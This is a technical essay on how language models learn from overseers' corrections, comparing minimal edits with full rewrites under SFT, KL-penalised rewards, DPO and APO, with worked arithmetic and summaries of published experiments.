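Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) compared real versions of the two kinds of correction in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*. They asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, questions in mathematics, coding and common sense, and had GPT-4 correct its answers with as few changes as possible. The edited answers had an average perplexity of 2.47 under Mistral, compared with 3.81 for answers that GPT-4 wrote from scratch. At their average lengths of 134 and 165 tokens, these come to roughly 120 and 220 nats per answer. Some of Mistral's answers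 were presumably already correct, which would lower the average perplexity of the edited set. Answers written by people had higher perplexity than those written by any of the models.

In a second test, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase its own solutions, then separated the versions by perplexity. For school mathematics problems, Mistral's perplexity was 2.20 on the more familiar versions and 5.58 on the less familiar ones. Over 180 tokens, that is a difference of nearly 170 nats in log-probability, though the paraphrases were meant to preserve meaning. This is the clearest evidence that a string's probability is a poor measure of how probable its content is.

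*InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar order among several sources of corrected mathematical reasoning. The model being trained assigned the highest probability to its own reasoning with one corrected step, then to its own complete rewrites, then to text from the larger model DeepSeek-R1, and then to reference solutions written by people or by Gemini.

The size of the gap depends on who writes the text and which model scores it. Wu and colleagues used a base model that had already trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. On competition problems that it could solve but its successor could not, its perplexity was 1.24 on R1's reasoning and 1.70 on Claude's. On problems that neither could solve, its perplexity was 1.82 on R1's reasoning and 8.76 on Claude's. Familiar style kept perplexity low even on hard problems, although each group contains only a handful of problems.

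*Voice Under Revision* (2026) scored personal stories with GPT-2, an early model not trained as an assistant. The human originals had a perplexity of 22.8, and rewrites by three current assistants ranged from 17.7 to 21.8. Assistant training seems to widen this gap. G. and Lindsey found that assistant models predict the next token with more certainty when reading their own answers than when reading another model's, while the base model they tested showed almost no difference. They measured uncertainty about the next token rather than surprise at the actual one, so their figures support the direction of the effect but not its size for corrections.

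The premise that overseers write text the model is unlikely to produce is broadly right about exact wording, especially when a person writes a full answer. To find out whether the model is also unlikely to express the same content, a developer has to look at what it says.

### Counting answers and giving hints

The direct method is to sample many answers, judge each by its meaning and count those that make the overseer's point. If none does, the count gives only an upper limit on how often the model would make it. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 failures one can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 0.00037. If the rate were at that limit, an advantage of 0.79 would be enough to raise it to even odds at β = 0.1. But the true rate could be far lower, and *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that a count of zero cannot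 distinguish a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

One successful sample gives a lower limit on the probability that the model makes the point, because, as *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) notes, a meaning is at least as probable as all the distinct texts found to express it combined. This helps with one-word answers. For an answer as long as the pasta explanation, the limit from a single text might be only a few in 100 million, even if the model makes the point every time.

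Hints can show whether a model can produce content that it rarely produces unaided. Yang, Bai and colleagues took 334 mathematics problems that a model with 4 billion parameters had failed 128 times each. With 32 further attempts it solved 40 of them, at an average success rate of about one in 1,000, so the earlier failures did not mean that it could never solve these problems. They then had the model compare a failed attempt with a reference solution and replace the first wrong step. The model solved 80 problems when it continued from the corrected step and 29 when it continued from the original error. The researchers discarded corrections that gave away the final answer, so the model still had to finish the solution itself.

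A hint for the pasta question should not give away the answer. "Check whether cold air is really the cause" would test what the model can work out, whereas "think about air pressure" would supply the correction. If the model cites pressure after the first hint, it already had the information but was unlikely to use it without a hint. If it doesn't, it may lack the information or need a better hint.

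### When wording and content do not come apart

An overseer who finds the pasta answer curt might rewrite it in a warmer tone. A paraphrase that keeps the facts could lose the warmth, which is all the overseer added. Which answers count as equivalent therefore depends on what the overseer would accept. The calculation for classes still works, but the class is now all answers that are warm enough, regardless of their claims about pressure. The hint is a plain instruction to be warmer. If the model then writes warmly, it could already produce that tone but was unlikely to do so by default.

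Average surprise per word can hide how unlikely a refusal is. Suppose the model almost always answers a certain request, and gives the first word of a refusal a probability of one in 10,000. It then gives each of the next 30 words a probability of 0.9. The total surprise is 12.4 nats, or 0.4 per word, so by this average the refusal looks more natural than the model's own pasta answer. Most of the surprise, 9.2 nats, comes from the first word. If refusals as a group also have a probability of one in 10,000, raising them to even odds requires an advantage of 0.92 at β = 0.1, and the refusal's exact wording hardly matters.

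A model can easily produce the words "I'm not sure", but whether they are the right answer depends on whether it can answer the question reliably. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese that assigned much higher probability to real historical events than to invented ones, yet expressed doubt more often on questions it could answer than on those it could not. Its training texts used such phrases rhetorically. This is one unusual model, but it shows why a developer has to check whether expressions of doubt appear where the model is likely to be wrong, and not just count them. The overseer's own doubt may not be a good guide to this, since the overseer and the model can answer different questions.

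If researchers named an effect last month, the model can describe the effect in many ways, but no paraphrase can replace the new term itself. If the term has four word-pieces, each with probability 0.001, its log-probability is −27.6 nats, and offsetting that at β = 0.1 takes an advantage of about 2.8. When the name is arbitrary, no hint short of the name itself will lead the model to produce it, so the string and the content are both improbable and the model lacks the information. The explanation around the term can still be easy to learn.

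A proof by another route can fall into either group. If the overseer wants any valid proof, the class includes every route the model might find. If the overseer wants a specific route, perhaps because it generalises, the class may be tiny even though the model often proves the theorem. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) add in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* that experts leave out steps a human reader can fill in, so their text may be improbable even where the model could follow the argument. They also report that, on hard problems, knowing the final answer did not enable their model to construct sound reasoning towards it. For a proof, then, the informative hint is a step along the overseer's route, and one should count how often the model completes that route rather than how often it reaches the right conclusion.

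## How each training objective treats an improbable correction

An improbable correction can end up with very different probabilities depending on the training objective. The argument that a model cannot learn such a correction assumes that all KL-regularized fine-tuning has the same optimum as maximizing a reward minus KL(trained‖reference). But developers also add KL penalties to supervised fine-tuning, sometimes as KL(reference‖trained), and DPO uses the reference model differently from either.

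Penalised reward training moves the model towards π*, the optimum of its objective. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) shows that SFT would do the same if its target texts were drawn from π*. An overseer's corrections come from the overseer's distribution instead, so SFT on them pulls the model towards that distribution.

### Supervised fine-tuning with a penalty

Take again the case with two possible answers, where a minimal edit starts out e⁻²⁰ times as likely as the usual answer and a full rewrite e⁻²⁴⁰ times as likely. Let q be the correction's probability under the reference model and p its probability under the trained model. The developer runs SFT on the correction and adds a penalty:

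loss = −α ln p + KL penalty

The weight α sets how much the correction counts relative to the penalty, so it plays the part of 1/β in reward-based training. With the reference model first in the penalty, the loss is

−α ln p + q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

Its slope is zero when (α + q)/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which gives

p = (α + q)/(1 + α)

For a tiny q this is α/(1 + α), so when α = 1 the correction ends at a probability of 0.5, however improbable it was before training. *PG-SFT* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning agents, gives the same result for one token in a full vocabulary. A penalty of weight λ turns the training target into a mixture, with weight 1/(1 + λ) on the demonstrated token and the rest on the reference model's distribution.

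With the trained model first, the loss is

−α ln p + p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

and its slope is zero when

ln(odds after training) = ln(odds before training) + α/p

No simple formula gives p, but trial and error finds it quickly. For α = 1 and the minimal edit, p is about 0.058. This satisfies the equation because the log-odds of 0.058 are −2.8, which is 17.2 above −20, and 1/0.058 is also 17.2. For the full rewrite, p is about 0.0043.

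In reward-based training, the last term of that equation is the reward advantage divided by β, which doesn't depend on how rare the correction is. In SFT it is α/p, which is very large when p is very small. The average reward weights each text by its probability, so raising a text's probability from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰ adds almost nothing to it, while the same change lowers the SFT loss by 115 nats.

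The table gives the correction's final probability under four objectives. The reward-based rows assume an advantage of 1.

| Objective | Minimal edit, β = 1 | Full rewrite, β = 1 | Minimal edit, β = 0.1 | Full rewrite, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, KL(trained‖reference) | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| Reward, KL(reference‖trained) | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁵³ | 0.90 | 0.90 |
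| SFT, KL(trained‖reference) | 0.058 | 0.0043 | 0.50 | 0.042 |
| SFT, KL(reference‖trained) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

In the third row, the final probability is roughly α divided by the gap in nats. The full rewrite starts e²²⁰ times less likely than the minimal edit and ends about 14 times less likely at β = 1, so not every KL penalty keeps an improbable text improbable. The penalty still matters, because a model that gives the correction one time in 230 has hardly changed its behaviour.

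Developers use both directions. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) puts the trained model first, and *PG-SFT* tests a penalty with the reference model first. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared the two on three benchmarks, two of them medical, and got more consistent improvements with the reference model first. Those benchmarks measure accuracy on exam questions, so the results don't show which direction is better for corrections.

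A method's label can also be misleading. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that code which estimates KL(trained‖reference) without bias can still push the model in a biased direction, depending on how the training loop uses the estimate. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) report in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* that some reinforcement learning recipes in effect penalize KL(reference‖trained) instead. To predict what will happen to a correction, a developer has to know which penalty the code applies.

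### Rewards with the penalty reversed

The second row of the table comes from Zhao and colleagues' analysis. They study bandits, problems in which a learner sees a prompt, picks one answer and receives a reward. With KL(reference‖trained) as the penalty, the optimum is

π*(y|x) = β × π_ref(y|x) / (λ − r(x,y))

where λ is a number just above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities sum to 1. With the usual penalty, the reward can multiply a text's probability by at most e^(H/β). Here λ can lie extremely close to the correction's reward, which makes the denominator tiny and the multiplier as large as it needs to be. At β = 0.1 the correction reaches 0.90 from any starting point. At β = 1 it reaches only the square root of its original probability.

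Zhao and colleagues also consider a reference model that gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, as a sampler with a shortlist does. KL(trained‖reference) is then infinite for any model that uses the answer. KL(reference‖trained) rises by only −ln(1 − s) when a share s of the probability moves to that answer, or 0.69 nats when s is half. Under this second penalty, if the answer has a reward of 1 and the usual one has a reward of 0, the optimal model gives the new answer a probability of 1 − β whenever β is below 1.

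The developer cannot find this optimum from the reference model's own answers. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the dataset contains only the usual answer, so it looks the same whether the missing answer earns 1, in which case the model should give it most of the time, or 0, in which case the model should never give it. Their algorithm handles this uncertainty by treating any answer absent from the data as if it earned the lowest possible reward.

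A tiny but positive probability causes a milder form of the same difficulty. In the simplest setting, the number of samples that guarantees a good result grows with the square of the largest ratio of an answer's probability at the optimum to its probability under the reference model. For the minimal edit at β = 0.1, that ratio is about 440 million. Reversing the penalty therefore removes the obstacle in the optimum but leaves the sampling problem, so the developer still has to supply the overseer's text.

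### What the two-answer case leaves out

The calculations so far treat a whole answer as one outcome, but a penalty on SFT usually applies at each token of the correction. The pasta rewrite had 26 words with a probability of 0.05 each. With α = 1 and the reference model first, the probability of each word would rise to 0.525. The log probability of the whole text would rise from −77.9 nats to −16.8, slightly above the −17.3 of the model's own answer before training. Each word would then have more than half the probability, so a model that always picks the most likely word would reproduce the rewrite exactly.

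With the trained model first in the penalty, each word would reach a probability of about 0.40, and the whole text would reach a log-probability of −24.1 nats. The two penalties differ far less here than in the table because no single word is very improbable. They differ more on rare words. For example, "presses", which had a surprise of 7.0 nats in the more detailed figures, would reach a probability of 0.50 under one penalty and 0.18 under the other.

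Training may also stop long before the optimum. Suppose gradient descent adjusts the correction's log-odds directly. While p is tiny, the SFT loss has a slope of almost exactly −1, so each step raises the log-odds by about the learning rate. At a rate of 0.1, closing a gap of 20 nats takes about 200 steps. The slope of the average reward is p(1 − p), which starts near e⁻²⁰, so reward-based training hardly changes the log-odds. The slope of the KL(trained‖reference) penalty contains the same factor, so the penalty has almost no effect until the correction has become fairly common. In a short run, the number of steps may therefore matter more than the penalty.

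The largest omission is that a real model has no separate dial for each answer. It uses the same parameters for every text, so an update on one correction changes the probabilities of others, on the same prompt and elsewhere. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, break the effect of one small update into three factors:

change in log-probabilities ≈ −(learning rate) × A × K × G

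G is the difference between the model's predictions and the training target. K measures how strongly the training text and the observed text depend on the same parameters in the same way, so if K is large, learning one text also raises the probability of the other. A converts the resulting changes in scores into changes in log-probability, given the model's current predictions.

Ren and Sutherland tested the account on models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each on 5,000 examples and tracked the probabilities of related texts for 500 of the prompts. The target's probability rose throughout SFT. Paraphrases of the target, which the model never trained on, became slightly more likely at first and then less likely. As the target became more likely, training on it did less to raise the probability of similar texts, while the probability it gained had to come from other texts.

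A short training run on the overseer's text seems to make the model more likely to make the same point in other words, whereas a long run makes the exact wording more likely and paraphrases less likely. This bears on whether the model learns the content of a correction or its wording. The evidence is indirect because it comes from tracking a few paraphrases, which can become rarer even as the model makes the same point more often in other ways.

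A correction can also appear in answers to questions it wasn't meant for. When Ren and Sutherland's models learned the preferred answer to one prompt, that answer also became more probable in reply to other prompts. They suggest that this explains some of the false statements models make after SFT. In the pasta case, a model might start to mention thin air when asked why bread rises faster in the mountains, where it is relevant, but also when asked why an electric car's engine is quiet, where it is irrelevant.

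In the same tests, the models treated all texts written by ChatGPT as very similar, even when their meanings differed. Training on one of these texts raised the probability of the others. If the same holds for other overseers, training on corrections about many topics would reinforce their shared style more reliably than any single point they make.

### Why DPO can make both answers less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the gains of the correction and the original, which measure how far each has moved from its reference log-probability. If a fraction w of overseers prefer the correction, the loss is lowest when

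gap = ln[w/(1 − w)]/β

With w = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the gap is 22 nats. The minimal edit is then favored over the usual answer by about 7 to 1, while the full rewrite still has odds of only e⁻²¹⁸. Reward-based training with an advantage of 2.2 would give the same odds. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the same balance, in which DPO raises an answer's probability as long as its true chance of winning exceeds the chance the model implies. But a correction usually appears in the data only once, as the winner, so w is 1. No finite gap then satisfies the objective, and the gap keeps growing until training ends.

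The loss also doesn't determine how the gap between the correction and the original opens. Suppose the model gives its original answer 90 per cent of the time, a third answer 10 per cent, and the correction, a minimal edit, almost never. Suppose also that each answer has its own score. DPO raises the correction's score and lowers the original's by equal amounts. After each has changed by 5 nats, the gap is 10 nats and the loss at β = 0.1 has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31. The original has fallen to 6 per cent and the third answer has risen to 94 per cent, while the correction is still below 3 in a million.

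The overseer succeeds by accident if the third answer mentions thin air, but if it claims that mountains are closer to the sun, one error has replaced another. The training data doesn't contain this third answer, so DPO has no information about it. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirmed in experiments that when the combined probability of the preferred and rejected answers falls, the lost probability moves to answers outside the data.

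In this example the correction becomes more likely, but in a real network it can become less likely while the loss improves, as long as the original falls further. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. After DPO training to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" in a 1-billion-parameter model fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of the exact token "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this did no harm because the probability moved to variants such as lower-case "yes".

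A language model scores each word in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the word's vector with the model's internal state. For one-word answers, DPO moves the internal state in the direction of the better word's vector minus the worse word's. When the two words are similar, the subtraction removes most of what their vectors have in common. The remaining direction may have little to do with the better word, and the update also raises the score of any other word whose vector points that way.

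For longer answers, Razin and colleagues compute a similarity score from the model's internal states on the preferred and rejected answers. They trained three models on sets of 512 pairs chosen by this score, and the higher the score, the more the preferred answers' probability fell. The number of edits between the two answers did not predict the fall, although *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) also finds the risk greatest for similar pairs. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probability of both preferred and rejected answers fell on test prompts too.

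DPO can weaken the behaviour it is meant to train. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, with pairs of the model's own answers as training data. For more than 70 per cent of prompts, both answers were refusals, one judged better than the other. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent after training. Adding an SFT term for the preferred answers prevented the drop. Training only on the 5 per cent of pairs with the least similar answers raised the refusal rate further.

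Ren and Sutherland point to a different cause, which they call the squeezing effect. Lowering the probability of an already improbable answer also lowers the probability of almost all other answers and raises that of the model's most likely one. In their DPO runs, every preferred, rejected and paraphrased answer they tracked became less likely. Over eight passes through the data, the log-probability of the text made of the model's most likely token at each position rose from −113 to −63. They suggest that this concentration can make a model repeat itself.

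Corrections partly avoid the problem of DPO pushing down an improbable answer, because the rejected answer is the model's own and starts out likely. This protection fades as training makes that answer less likely. Ren and Sutherland reduced the problem by first running SFT on both the preferred and the rejected answers, which made the rejected answers more probable before DPO began. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a model trained the ordinary way 69 per cent of the time, and Claude did so 60 per cent of the time. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes changing the optimizer instead.

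In the same runs, paraphrases of the preferred answers lost probability more slowly than paraphrases of the rejected ones, although the model trained on neither set of paraphrases. This result is more encouraging because the learned preference carried over to other wordings, even though all of them became less likely.

### An experiment on user edits

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares these objectives on data that closely resembles an overseer's corrections. In its setting, users edit a writing assistant's drafts. Each edited draft can serve as a target for SFT or as the preferred response in a DPO pair. A developer could also use the amount the user changed as a penalty in reinforcement learning.

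Their theory rests on three assumptions. First, for any two texts, the user's odds of editing one into the other rather than the reverse must match the ratio of the texts' probabilities under π*, the optimum of penalised training. The user must also have some minimum chance, γ, of turning any draft directly into the best answer. Second, the model must be able to represent both π* and the distribution of edited texts. Third, for the DPO result only, the data must cover the relevant answers well enough to compare models.

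Under these assumptions, SFT has an error that more data cannot remove. It trains the model to write what users produce after one round of editing, and one round closes only part of the distance to π*, though at least a fraction γ. SFT works well when users fix everything at once, because γ is then high. The DPO result doesn't depend on γ. The reinforcement learning result depends on how well the reference model covers π* and how simple the cost is to predict.

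The first assumption excludes many full rewrites. In the two-answer case with an advantage of 1 and β = 0.1, π* gives the full rewrite odds of e⁻²³⁰. An overseer who fitted the assumption would be e²³⁰ times more willing to change the rewrite back into the model's answer than to change the answer into the rewrite, which is absurd. The minimal edit to the pasta answer doesn't have this problem, because π* favours it by about 2,000 to 1.

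The DPO guarantee has a similar limit, because the number of examples it requires includes a factor that grows with the largest change in log-probability. Raising the minimal edit from e⁻²⁰ to even odds at β = 0.1 makes that factor about 2,400. For the full rewrite, it exceeds 10⁴¹. Fewer examples than the guarantee requires may be enough, but the theory gives no assurance about corrections far from the model's own text.

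Misra and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the assistant, which summarized articles and wrote emails, and a larger model, Qwen 3 32B, as the editor. Each of four kinds of article came with preferences that only the editor could see, such as bullet points or a question-and-answer format. A strong editor applied all the preferences for an article, while a weak editor applied a random selection each time. The researchers collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each type of editor.

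They then tested every model on 200 new examples per task with the strong editor, and repeated this with three random seeds. The edit cost is the number of words that the editor inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the assistant's draft. Lower is better, and the cost can exceed 1. The column headings show which editor supplied the training data.

| Training | Summaries, strong editor | Summaries, weak editor | Emails, strong editor | Emails, weak editor |
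|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO and SFT losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

SFT nearly halved the cost of summaries with a strong editor's data and barely changed it with a weak editor's, as the theory predicts. With the weak editor's data, DPO beat SFT on both tasks. The difference is clear for emails but not for summaries, where the SFT result varied by 0.19 between seeds. With Llama 3.3 70B as the test editor instead, SFT and DPO were almost equal on summaries from weak-editor data, at 0.77 and 0.78.

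For summaries with the strong editor, DPO made the assistant worse than no training, while the joint loss reduced the amount of editing by more than three quarters. The strong editor changed nearly as many words as the untrained model's summaries contained, which means many of its edits must have been close to full rewrites. These results fit the account of DPO above, in which the comparison makes the original less probable without making the correction common, and an SFT term raises the correction's probability. Misra and colleagues did not track the probabilities, though, so other explanations remain possible. The joint loss also did no better than the untrained model on emails with weak-editor data.

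Repetition complicates the comparison. Both DPO and the joint loss produced models that tended to repeat text until they hit the 1,000-token limit, even after a search over training settings. The researchers cut off every method's output after 200 characters of repetition, and the costs in the table were calculated after this trimming. One would expect repetition from Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect, but adding SFT in the joint loss did not cure it.

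Misra and colleagues found the reinforcement learning method too hard to implement, so they did not run it, and their SFT had no KL penalty. The experiment therefore tests neither the original argument about penalised rewards nor the two penalties on SFT derived above. It does show that training on edits can change a model's behaviour on new prompts. The joint model learned to write summaries as questions and answers without being instructed to, though it sometimes missed preferences such as adding emojis. These preferences are about form, and the edit cost doesn't separate wording from content, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would learn a corrected fact as readily as a format.

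## Minimal edits compared with full rewrites

A minimal edit starts out far more probable under the model than a full rewrite, so most training objectives can more easily make it common. But a full rewrite may teach the model more, because it may contain much more of what the overseer knows, while an edit mostly repeats text the model could already write. Comparisons of the two are also hard to interpret, because a larger correction usually contains more of the overseer's words, which makes it hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of authorship.

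### The case for changing little

The pasta edit keeps the model's first 12 words, up to "because the air", then teaches "pressure" where the model wrote "there". By the invented figures, the model writes those exact words about once in 4,000 attempts, so it will reach that point again. In the full rewrite, "presses" follows "The air is thinner up high and", an opening the model would produce about once in 10 billion attempts. Training on the rewrite teaches the model how to continue that opening, which it will almost never use unless it generalizes to other openings.

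The same problem occurs in imitation learning, where a system learns by copying an expert. A learner trained only on the expert's demonstrations makes small mistakes, which take it into situations the demonstrations don't cover. Ross and colleagues addressed this in 2011 with DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner acts, the expert says what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on those answers. A minimal edit works similarly, since the model writes up to the error and the overseer shows what should have come next.

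*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) adapts the idea by letting a model start a task and having an expert model finish it. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) mixes actions by a teacher and a learner in the same attempt. At 4 and 8 billion parameters, its software agents did better than agents trained with SFT, GRPO (reward-based training that compares several attempts at the same task) or on-policy distillation, in which a teacher grades the learner's own text token by token. Both papers support teaching from a point the model reaches by itself, but they don't show that the correction should be short, because the expert may write long stretches in both methods.

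Small corrections could also add up over several rounds. In the theory of Misra and colleagues, one round of SFT on user edits closes at least a fraction γ of the distance to the best model. If the developer collects new edits on the trained model's drafts and trains again, the remaining distance after t rounds is at most (1 − γ)ᵗ of the original, apart from sampling error. With γ at 0.2, at most about 11 per cent of it would remain after ten rounds. The proof relies on the same strong assumption about users as before, and the researchers did not run the multi-round procedure.

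A minimal edit also isolates the error. The minimal edit of the pasta answer differs from the original only in the cause it gives. The full rewrite also differs in its tone, the mention of 100 °C and the choice of spaghetti, so comparing it with the original doesn't show which of these changes made the answer better.

### The case for answering afresh

Some faults can't be traced to one part of an answer. Suppose a user asks how to cook pasta in the mountains, and the model writes three accurate paragraphs on boiling points but never says to cook it for longer. The overseer can't fix this by replacing a word, because the answer needs a different plan. A proof whose approach cannot work also needs a new plan. Even when a fault is confined to one passage, later sentences may depend on it, so correcting only that passage can make the answer inconsistent.

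Full rewrites also have an advantage under plain SFT, which pushes up the score of each target word by one minus the word's current probability. In the minimal edit, "pressure" and "lower" receive 1.05 of a total push of 13.05, or 8 per cent, and the rest goes into repeating the model's own words. In the full rewrite, using the more detailed figures, "thinner", "presses" and "less" receive 2.96 of 21.7, or 14 per cent. SFT on the rewrite therefore pushes almost three times as hard on the physics, though much of the training also goes to what the rewrite says about spaghetti.

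### Revising or answering afresh with the same strong model

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a controlled test. The researchers collected answers to 32,000 prompts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and used the stronger GPT-4 Turbo to produce better answers in two ways. For the dataset they call CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions), they gave GPT-4 Turbo the small model's answer with instructions to improve it minimally and copy everything that needed no correction. For the other dataset, GPT-4 Turbo answered the prompt afresh. Each dataset had about 29,000 pairs after the researchers discarded badly formatted answers and revisions that changed the length too much.

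The revisions shared 43 per cent of their tokens with the originals, and the fresh answers shared 24 per cent, counted as a share of all the tokens in either text. Turning the original into the revision took 1,108 single-character changes on average, compared with 1,607 for the fresh answer. Two separate answers by the small model shared 39 per cent of their tokens and were 1,258 changes apart, so the revisions were hardly minimal. In the one example the researchers print, GPT-4 Turbo corrects a miscount of Parisian restaurants, then adds a remark about the city's status as a culinary capital. The experiment therefore compares substantial revisions with fresh answers and doesn't test edits of only a word or two.

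Newer models also change more than they need to. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions and asked leading models to fix them. For one bug that needed a one-line change, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the average excess change from 0.195 to 0.131, where zero means no more than the fix required. It also raised the share of working repairs by 2.3 percentage points. A developer who wants minimal edits from an AI overseer has to ask for them, and should check how much the overseer changed.

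D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also designed new objectives, which they call Anchored Preference Optimization (APO). Unlike DPO, APO specifies whether each answer should become more or less likely. Writing r for β times an answer's gain, the two main versions are

APO-zero loss = −σ(r of better answer) + σ(r of worse answer)

APO-down loss = σ(r of better answer) − σ(r of better answer − r of worse answer)

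APO-zero raises the probability of the better answer in a pair and lowers that of the worse one. APO-down lowers both, but lowers the worse one's more. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend APO-zero when the better answers are higher in quality than what the model usually writes, and APO-down when they are lower.

The logistic function flattens away from zero, so APO's push on an answer weakens as the answer's probability moves away from its starting value. In the two-answer case at β = 0.1, the push on the minimal edit would fall to 44 per cent of its initial strength by the time the edit became as likely as the usual answer. The push on the full rewrite would be about six billion times weaker than at the start by the time the rewrite became that likely. APO-zero would raise the rewrite's probability but would, in practice, never make that exact text common.

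The researchers trained the small model for 18 passes through each dataset and tested it after every pass on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The model scored 41.45 per cent before training. The table shows the change in percentage points for the best of the 18 versions and their average.

| Objective | Revised answers, best | Revised answers, average | Fresh answers, best | Fresh answers, average |
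|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +0.65 | −0.91 | +2.45 | +0.49 |
| DPO | +0.55 | −1.68 | −5.00 | −6.94 |
| APO-zero | +7.65 | +2.93 | −1.70 | −2.72 |
| APO-down | −1.05 | −5.22 | −6.50 | −12.51 |

The two results that contrast most strikingly, +7.65 for revisions with APO-zero and −5.00 for fresh answers with DPO, differ in both the training objective and the type of correction. When the objective is the same, revisions lead by 5.6 points under DPO and 9.4 under APO-zero, while fresh answers lead by 1.8 under SFT.

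The SFT figure for revisions may be wrong. The published table gives an identical best score, average and spread for SFT on a different dataset, which suggests a copying error. The results on a second version of the benchmark have no such duplicate, and SFT on fresh answers again does better than SFT on revisions, with best improvements of 5.05 and 2.70 points respectively.

The overall advantage of revisions also looks much smaller on that second version. APO-zero on revisions is still the best combination, at +5.95, but it leads SFT on fresh answers by less than a point. Choosing the best of 18 versions by test score inflates every method's result, and the lead in average scores is 1.7 points. About half of the net improvement on the first version came from trivia questions, on which accuracy rose from 34 to 49 per cent. The revisions are unlikely to have taught the model those particular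 facts, so training probably changed how it used knowledge it already had.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain the gap between the datasets by noting that objectives like DPO train the model on any difference between two answers. Most differences in a revised pair are improvements, but many in a fresh pair are irrelevant, and the model learns those too. SFT doesn't compare answers, so it misses this benefit of revisions and mostly retrains the model on its own words. This fits the arithmetic in the pasta example, though the experiment did not measure which words the model learned.

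The researchers also tracked the probabilities of original and revised answers on 100 pairs kept out of training. Training moved the model towards the revisions, but it still gave the originals a higher probability afterwards, because the revisions had been much less likely to begin with. The probabilities changed similarly with fresh answers, although the benchmark results were very different, so a rise in the probability of the overseer's text is a poor measure of how much the model improves. The best model in the study got better at answering questions but still gave the reviser's wording a lower probability than its own. Because these prompts were new, the result doesn't show whether the model had memorised the revisions it trained on.

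### Edits that the model writes itself

In CLAIR, a stronger model writes the new words. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) instead has the model revise its own answers. People marked 1,303 passages they disliked in 277 long answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gave their reasons. The model then fixed the passages in each answer one at a time, from left to right. Annotators took 455 seconds to mark passages in a pair of answers and choose the better one, 9 per cent longer than just choosing.

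The researchers call the last version of each answer a full rewrite, but it is closer to a thorough edit than to a fresh answer, because they had asked the model to address the marked passages and keep the length about the same. They compared several ways of building training pairs and rated the resulting models by Elo, a scale from chess that turns wins and losses into a score. Four people judged 263 pairs of answers to 40 new prompts, and an automatic judge compared 2,898 pairs on 138 prompts.

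| Training | Training pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, automatic judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 1383 | 1355 |
| SFT on the last versions | none | 1377 | 1353 |
| Two sampled answers, ranked by a person | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and last version | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Each version and the next, reduced sample | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Each version and the next | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

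In the abstract, CH-Wang and colleagues write that their stepwise method outperforms both ordinary preference ranking and full rewrites. The table supports the claim about preference ranking. Against full rewrites, the stepwise model scored 1634 to 1612, which means that human judges would prefer it about 53 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 155 points in its favour to 52 against it, and the researchers call the improvement statistically insignificant in the body of the paper. With equal numbers of pairs, the automatic judge slightly preferred the model trained on the last versions.

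A clearer result favors larger corrections. Training on answers with every marked fault fixed scored 182 points higher, according to the automatic judge, than training on answers with only the first one fixed. The model wrote all the new text, so authorship can't explain the difference. But the larger corrections also fixed more faults, which may be the whole reason.

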